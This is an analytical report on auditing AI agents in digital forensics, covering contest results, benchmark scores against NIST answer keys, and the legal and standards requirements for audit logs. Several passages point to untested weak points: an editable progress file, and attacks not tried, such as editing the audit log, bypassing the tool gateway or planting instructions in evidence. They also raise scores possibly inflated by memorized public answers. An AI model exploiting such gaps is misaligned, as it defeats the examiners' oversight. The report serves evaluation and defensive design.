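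Protocol SIFT++ reported a rootkit, malware that hides itself from the operating system, and labelled the finding "confirmed". When someone reproduced the investigation independently, its Skeptic reran the tools and withdrew the claim as a "symbol artifact". Programs that analyse memory use symbol tables to find the operating system's data structures, and a wrong table can make healthy memory look altered, which is presumably what happened here. The Skeptic was right to withdraw the claim, but an examiner who stopped after the first run would have reported a rootkit that wasn't there.

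A judge also reports that another finalist investigated again and withdrew four of its own false positives. SANS doesn't give the total number of findings in that investigation, so the four could be a small share or most of them.

The contest encouraged self-correction, which makes some of the examples less convincing. Every demonstration video had to include at least one self-correction, and the tie-breaking criterion also rewarded it. Teams therefore had good reason to prepare evidence on which their agents would reliably correct themselves. Bang's *Agentic-DART* describes a demonstration of this kind for an entry that didn't make the top five. The sample evidence contains a conflict between USB records and logins. The agent notices the conflict, searches a wider period and revises its hypothesis, and a test in the project's suite checks that the agent does this.

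That is a sensible software test, but it can't measure how often the agent would notice a mistake nobody had planted. The rootkit withdrawal is stronger evidence because it reversed a conclusion the system had already confirmed and occurred in an independent reproduction.

SANS doesn't say whether the withdrawn findings stayed in the logs. In Agentic-DART, withdrawn findings leave at least some trace, because the agent writes its hypothesis, its confidence and any open questions to a progress file in every round, and a reader can compare the rounds to see what changed. Bang describes a hash chain for the separate file of tool calls, but no such protection for the progress file. The history of the agent's conclusions may therefore be easier to edit than the history of its calls.

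### Mulder's scores against an answer key

Mulder found 119 of the 143 artefacts on a judge's test image, or 83 percent, and missed 24. That is a good result for software that works alone. The judge does not say how many findings were false or what the agent had to write for an artefact to count as identified. The scores that the developer has since published show how much that criterion can matter.

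Mulder ran three models on the Data Leakage Case, a practice case from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The answer key has 20 items. The developer ran each model three times with the same evidence, prompts and tools, and published every report and log. The percentages are medians:

| Model | Stated the exact fact | Found at least related evidence | Made claims that the key contradicts | Time per run |
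|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 95% | 10% | 68–79 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 90% | 20% | 52–70 minutes |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 75% | 20% | 60–63 minutes |

Claude's median run found something relevant to 19 of the 20 items but stated the exact serial number, file name, time or count for only nine. Its success rate was therefore 95 percent counting any relevant finding, or 45 percent counting only exact answers. The higher figure may be more useful to an incident responder who wants to know where to look, but a forensic report usually needs the exact fact.

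Results also varied widely between models, even though all of them used the same log and citation gate. Three further models, which the developer tried three times each and doesn't recommend, stated at most 5 percent of the facts exactly. A weak model can still overlook facts even when the gate ensures that the calls it cites are real.

All three models in the table made wrong claims, and the number of faulty claims may be higher than the developer's count. The developer counted only claims that contradict the answer key. Such claims were a small share of the faulty claims in the Android study, and a 20-item answer key doesn't cover most of what an agent might write about a disk.

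The answers to this case and to the M57 case, on which Protocol SIFT++ scored 1.00, are also public. A model may have been trained on them and attached a matching citation to a memorized answer. Scores on public cases are useful for comparing versions of a tool, but they may overstate how well the tool would do on a disk that nobody has discussed online.

### A perfect score on home-made evidence

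Agentic-DART shows most clearly that an agent can be easy to audit and still miss most of what matters. It exposes 70 read-only functions and no shell, hashes the files it reads and writes, and outputs no finding without a call identifier. In its demonstration, an attempt to run a shell command returns an error because no such function exists.

On the evidence that comes with the project, Bang measured a recall of 1.0, no false positives and no hallucinations. The results stayed the same when harmless log entries outnumbered the attack traces by about 30 to one. The developer then tried ten findings from another NIST practice case, which concerns a computer used by a hacker called "Mr. Evil":

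| Test | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence made for the project | Recall of 1.0 | — |
| NIST case, version 0.5.3 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| NIST case, version 0.5.4 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The test's design helps explain the difference. Bang built both the detection functions and the sample evidence, with help from the same AI assistant, so the functions were tested on the kinds of trace they were written to detect. The measuring script also seems to run those functions directly. If so, the absence of hallucinations is weak evidence of what a language model would write with the same tools.

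The NIST case required information from the Windows registry, and version 0.5.3 had no general parser for it. Bang added one, which made four more findings available. The citation rule and the hash chain affected neither the low score nor the improvement. Every finding in version 0.5.3's report could have cited a real call in an intact log, yet the report lacked nine of the ten expected answers.

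Bang deserves credit for publishing the low score and using it to decide what to build next. But the second score probably overstates the new version's recall, because it comes from the same ten findings that had exposed the missing parser. The sample is also so small that, even if Bang had drawn it at random, five out of ten would be compatible with a true recall between about 19 and 81 percent. The remaining gaps include Internet Explorer 6 browsing history and the contents of the Recycle Bin.

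Only a reviewer who knew to look for registry calls would have noticed from the log that there were none.

### What nobody measured

The trials don't show whether an audit log saves a reviewer time. SANS reports that one judge needed less than a minute to reproduce a finalist's claim of zero contradictions from a fresh copy of the code. This measures how fast a prepared check runs, not how long an examiner takes to decide whether a finding is true. To test whether the log saves time, a trial would have to compare reviewers working with and without it on reports with known errors.

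The published results also don't show how many errors the finding gates prevent. SANS suggested to entrants that an agent should produce fewer hallucinated findings than Protocol SIFT, but its announcements give no error rate for Protocol SIFT, so they don't show how much the winners improved on it. Even a comparison with that baseline wouldn't isolate the effect of the gates, because the teams also changed the tools and prompts.

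A developer could test a gate with far fewer than 1,775 evaluations by running the same agent on the same evidence with the gate on and off. If a quarter of the claims were unsupported without the gate, as in the Android study, and 15 percent with it, the developer would need about 250 claims from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The Android reports contained about 100 claims each, so the test would need at least three reports per version, and preferably more, because claims in the same report often share a mistake.

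False accusations also received less attention than missed attacks. To measure them, judges would have to run agents on uncompromised machines and count the findings. vinayvobbili tested his entry on a clean host and reports that it did not invent an attribution, but one machine is too few to estimate a rate.

The attacks in the second round targeted the systems under investigation. SANS's list of these attacks doesn't include attempts to edit the audit log, bypass the gateway, or influence the agent through instructions planted in the evidence. An entry could therefore have passed all three rounds with an unprotected log.

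## What courts, forensic standards and AI law ask of such logs

Examiners had to document their handling of digital evidence long before they used AI. In the United Kingdom, the Association of Chief Police Officers set out four principles for handling it, and examiners still cite the association's 2012 guide, although the association closed in 2015. Under the third principle, examiners should create and preserve an audit trail of every process they apply to the evidence, and an independent third party should be able to examine those processes and get the same result.

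A single call such as c-002 can meet this principle, because a second examiner can use the logged command to run the same parser on the same image and get the same rows. Rerunning the whole agent may not reproduce its results so exactly. It therefore seems sensible to apply the principle to each tool call and to treat the agent's conclusions like an examiner's opinions, which others test against the evidence. But the guide predates such agents and doesn't settle the question.

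The second principle requires anyone who accesses original data to be competent to do so and able to explain what their actions mean. A log can't supply that competence or understanding. An examiner who doesn't know why a ShimCache row doesn't prove execution will struggle under questioning in court, however complete her record of c-003.

ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline from 2012, covers finding, collecting, copying and preserving digital evidence. It distinguishes repeatability, where the same tools and conditions give the same result, from reproducibility, where different tools also give that result. Re-running the parser in c-002 tests repeatability, and running another developer's parser tests reproducibility. The guideline also calls for a custody record of who had access to the evidence, when and why. The examiner has to keep this record separately from the log.

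ISO/IEC 27042 (2015) covers the analysis and interpretation of digital evidence. It advises examiners to record enough about their analysis for an outsider to scrutinise it, and to keep facts apart from opinions in the report. Labelling findings "observed" or "inferred" separates the two if somebody checks the labels.

Laboratories seek accreditation under a third standard, ISO/IEC 17025. It requires a laboratory to validate the methods it has developed and to keep both the original and amended versions of any technical record it corrects. Append-only records of findings meet the second requirement almost automatically. None of the three standards requires a hash chain over the examiner's records.

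### Authenticity and reliability in US federal courts

US federal courts separate the question of whether evidence is authentic from the question of whether it is reliable. To show authenticity, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims. Expert evidence also has to be reliable, and the judge must find this more likely than not. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes the threshold for authenticity as significantly lower. Four of the Federal Rules of Evidence matter most for a forensic agent:

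| Rule | What a party has to show | What the log contributes | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | That a process or system produces an accurate result | The parser, settings and image behind c-002 | Tests showing that the parser decodes Prefetch files correctly |
| 902(13) | The same, through a qualified person's certificate instead of a live witness | Details for the certificate | Someone who can explain how Windows and the parser produce the record |
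| 902(14) | That data copied from a device is authentic, usually through a matching digest | The image's digest from c-001 | The digest taken when someone copied the original disk |
| 702 | That an expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied | The sources the agent read and what they returned | Evidence that the methods are reliable, and an expert who can defend the inference |

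Rules 902(13) and 902(14) spare a party from calling a witness, but the party has to notify the other side in advance and provide a detailed certificate. In LexBlog's example of Windows registry data about a USB device, the certificate would have to describe how Windows records the connection, why the process gives an accurate result and how the printout reflects what the registry contains. For F-001, the examiner could take the command and its output from the log, but she would have to add the same kind of explanation for the last run time in a Prefetch file.

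*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss the rule. One court in New York described the rule as the typical way to authenticate forensic extractions from phones, but refused to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages across the board because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. A certificate that listed only matching digests could meet the same objection.

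In the essay's sample, the party offering the evidence had used Rule 901(b)(9) in only two cases. Thirteen opinions mentioned the testimony of a witness with knowledge. The sample contains only written opinions, so it misses routine, undisputed cases, but it suggests that an examiner should be ready to explain her log in person.

A matching digest supports authenticity but has no bearing on whether an inference such as "wipe.exe ran" is true. Similarly, under the committee notes to Rule 902(13), the other side can still object that certified information is unreliable.

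According to Furman, Rule 702 also applies to an AI system that a testifying expert used to reach her conclusion. She can use the log to show that she had sufficient facts, for instance that the parser decoded all 180 Prefetch files. To show that the agent's method is reliable, she needs error rates from tests on known evidence. Mulder's published scores are data of this kind, but they come from a single practice case with 20 answers, which is a weak basis for an expert opinion.

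In a criminal trial, the examiner who approved the findings may have to testify. In Smith v. Arizona (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert may not explain her own opinion by telling the jury what an absent analyst stated in a forensic report. Furman reports that lower courts disagree on whether an expert may still rely on such a report without disclosing it, and that most seem not to allow it. A good log makes the original examiner's absence less of a problem, because a second examiner can rerun the parser and testify about her own result.

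### Proposed Rule 707

It isn't clear whether Rule 702 applies when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, perhaps through a technician who started the program but can't explain how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to the output itself.

As of December 2026, Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee published a first draft in August 2025, over the Justice Department's dissent. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department then sent a 13-page letter in which it predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". In May 2026, the committee revised the draft but decided not to publish it for another round of comment. In June, the Standing Committee, which oversees the rules committees, sent the proposal back for further study, according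 to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

The committee then heard from outside experts in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary software use. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules by November. According to the earlier Texas Law Review essay, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2029. A forensic case tried in the next few years will therefore almost certainly fall under the existing rules.

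The drafts are still a useful guide to what worries judges. The 2025 version covered "machine-generated evidence", which might have included the output of a Prefetch parser, but the 2026 version covers only products of artificial intelligence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, had suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Her wording would suit forensic agents because it distinguishes conclusions, such as "wipe.exe ran", from data, such as the parser's row for sync.exe. If the log stores tool outputs separately from findings, a court can treat them differently whatever term the final rule uses.

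The 2026 draft normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. Under its accompanying note, a court would usually also consider, among other things, which records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An audit log would therefore bear directly on whether a judge admits the evidence.

Most of the other points concern things outside the log. A court would also consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can access it. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts disputes over error rates, training data and validation studies, and warns that vendors of proprietary tools are reluctant to disclose this information. An examiner who uses a commercial language model can't disclose its training data because she doesn't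 have it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the draft allows an expert to show instead how the developers trained it and present validation studies with a low error rate.

The note also acknowledges that nobody can cross-examine an AI system, and suggests that the opposing party might instead point to earlier outputs that contradict the one in evidence. A lawyer doing so would want the revision history of F-002.

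### What SANS says about courtroom use

SANS Institute has described Protocol SIFT as not admissible in court. This is a developer's warning rather than a legal ruling, since US judges decide admissibility case by case. SANS says any capability meant for the courtroom would need formal validation, documentation review and peer scrutiny in line with established forensic standards.

An audit log would help with two of these. It is part of the documentation, and other examiners can use it to scrutinise individual findings. Validation means testing the whole system on evidence with known contents and measuring how often it goes wrong. The log helps a little here too, by showing whether the model version used in the case is the one the laboratory validated. If the provider has replaced the model since validation, the measured error rates may no longer apply.

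The SANS Institute also insists that the investigator, never the AI, validate, interpret and report the results. An examiner who does this will testify as an expert under Rule 702. Filing the agent's report unread would avoid that rule's reliability requirements by offering machine output without an expert, which Rule 707 was meant to prevent.

### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, mainly for safety and oversight. The records must help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market and supervise its operation. The article does not mention digests or hash chains, so in principle a plain text file that the operator can edit could satisfy it.

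Technical papers sometimes attribute requirements to Article 12 that it does not contain. Sharif writes that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. Article 12 of the adopted Act contains no such provision. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained one, which may be the source of the claim.

His August 2026 draft also states that the logging duty takes effect that month. This was the original timetable, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it in July. The duties for high-risk systems now apply from two dates:

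- **2 December 2027** for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include policing.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Whether a police force's forensic agent counts as high-risk depends on what the force uses it for. Annex III covers AI that police, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution. An agent that judges whether a suspect forged the timestamps on a disk would probably qualify. Annex III also covers AI that profiles people during an investigation, which might include an agent that works out someone's habits or movements from a phone.

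An agent that only decodes a disk and lists the programs that ran is harder to classify, because it finds evidence without judging its reliability. The 2021 proposal would have come closer to covering such an agent, since it listed crime analytics, meaning searches of large data sets for hidden patterns about people. The adopted Act left out crime analytics, and it exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. A police force might rely on this exemption for an agent that sorts files for an examiner, but it would have a weaker case for an agent that marks its own findings as confirmed.

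A company investigating a break-in on its own network falls outside the policing category. But Annex III separately lists AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts, so an agent used by a court-appointed expert might count as high-risk.

An older EU law, the 2016 data protection directive for law enforcement, also requires automated systems used by police to log each time someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the reason, the date and time and, as far as possible, the person responsible. The sample record for c-002 would fall short because it doesn't name the examiner who started the agent. A police force would need to add her identity and the purpose of the investigation.

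Companies may need the log for incident reports. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires important organisations to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, generally, a final report within a month. Brömme suggests a tamper-evident timeline could help establish when the organisation detected the incident and what it knew at each stage.

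### What an opposing party may ask to see

Baker Botts reports that only a handful of courts have decided how much of an expert's prompts and other AI work can enter the record. One federal case resembles the use of a forensic agent. In Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil, as described in Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), the expert Naomi Oreskes had used an AI program to narrow down the defendants' documents. A magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the plaintiff to hand over Oreskes's prompts and queries, reasoning that selecting the documents was part of her methodology.

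The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it, so it is a weak precedent for now, but its reasoning would apply easily to forensics. In the invented case, the model received about half a percent of the parser's output, and the other side has good reason to ask who or what chose that part.

Prompts can also be embarrassing. In a Texas case about a 2020 factory explosion, an engineer testifying for 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history midway through his deposition (questioning under oath before trial), although no court had ordered their disclosure. The pages included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury later assigned 3M 30 percent of the fault in a $61.5 million verdict, but nobody can tell how much the prompts contributed.

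A tool gateway would not have captured that request, because the user's instructions go to the model, not the tools. Suppose the operator in the invented case had told the agent to prove that a particular employee wiped the disk. All four audit records would look the same as if she had asked a neutral question. The opposing party therefore needs the instructions and the transcript as well as the log, and the operator should preserve them from the start.

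Parties are likely to dispute whether earlier versions of a finding must be disclosed. Experts' draft reports are usually exempt from disclosure in US federal civil cases, so an examiner might argue that revision 1 of F-002 was only a draft. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument for a claim that an agent wrote. In criminal cases, US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, which could include the output of c-004 even though no finding cites it.

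Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal, now before Ontario's attorney general, that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. An examiner could identify the system and supply the prompts from a careful log and transcript, but would depend on the model's developer for the training methods.

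### How long to keep the log

Under the AI Act, the developers and users of a high-risk system must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Claude Code's transcripts wouldn't last that long with the default settings. Six months is also too short for most forensic work, since a trial or an appeal may come years after the examination. In US civil litigation, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it deliberately lets them disappear to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume the lost records were unfavourable to that party.

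Data protection law, by contrast, can require erasure. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in certain cases, to have an organisation erase their personal data. A disk image may contain messages and photographs of many people who have nothing to do with the case. The regulation makes an exception for data needed for a legal claim, and where a police force must keep data as evidence, the police directive lets it restrict the data's use instead of erasing it. The conflict between keeping and erasing data therefore tends to begin when the case is over and these grounds no longer apply.

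By then, the operator can't remove c-002 from the log without breaking the hash chain. Sharif describes his placeholder records as compatible with Article 17, but only regulators and courts can decide that. A safer design keeps personal data, including names or telephone numbers in search commands, out of the chained records. If those records contain only salted digests of that data, the operator can later erase the stored data and the salts, and the chain will still verify.

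Nobody can check F-001 from the log without the stored output, so the operator should wait until the last appeal deadline has passed before erasing that output. She should then add a new log entry recording what she erased, when and on whose authority. Without that entry, a later reader couldn't tell lawful erasure from missing evidence.
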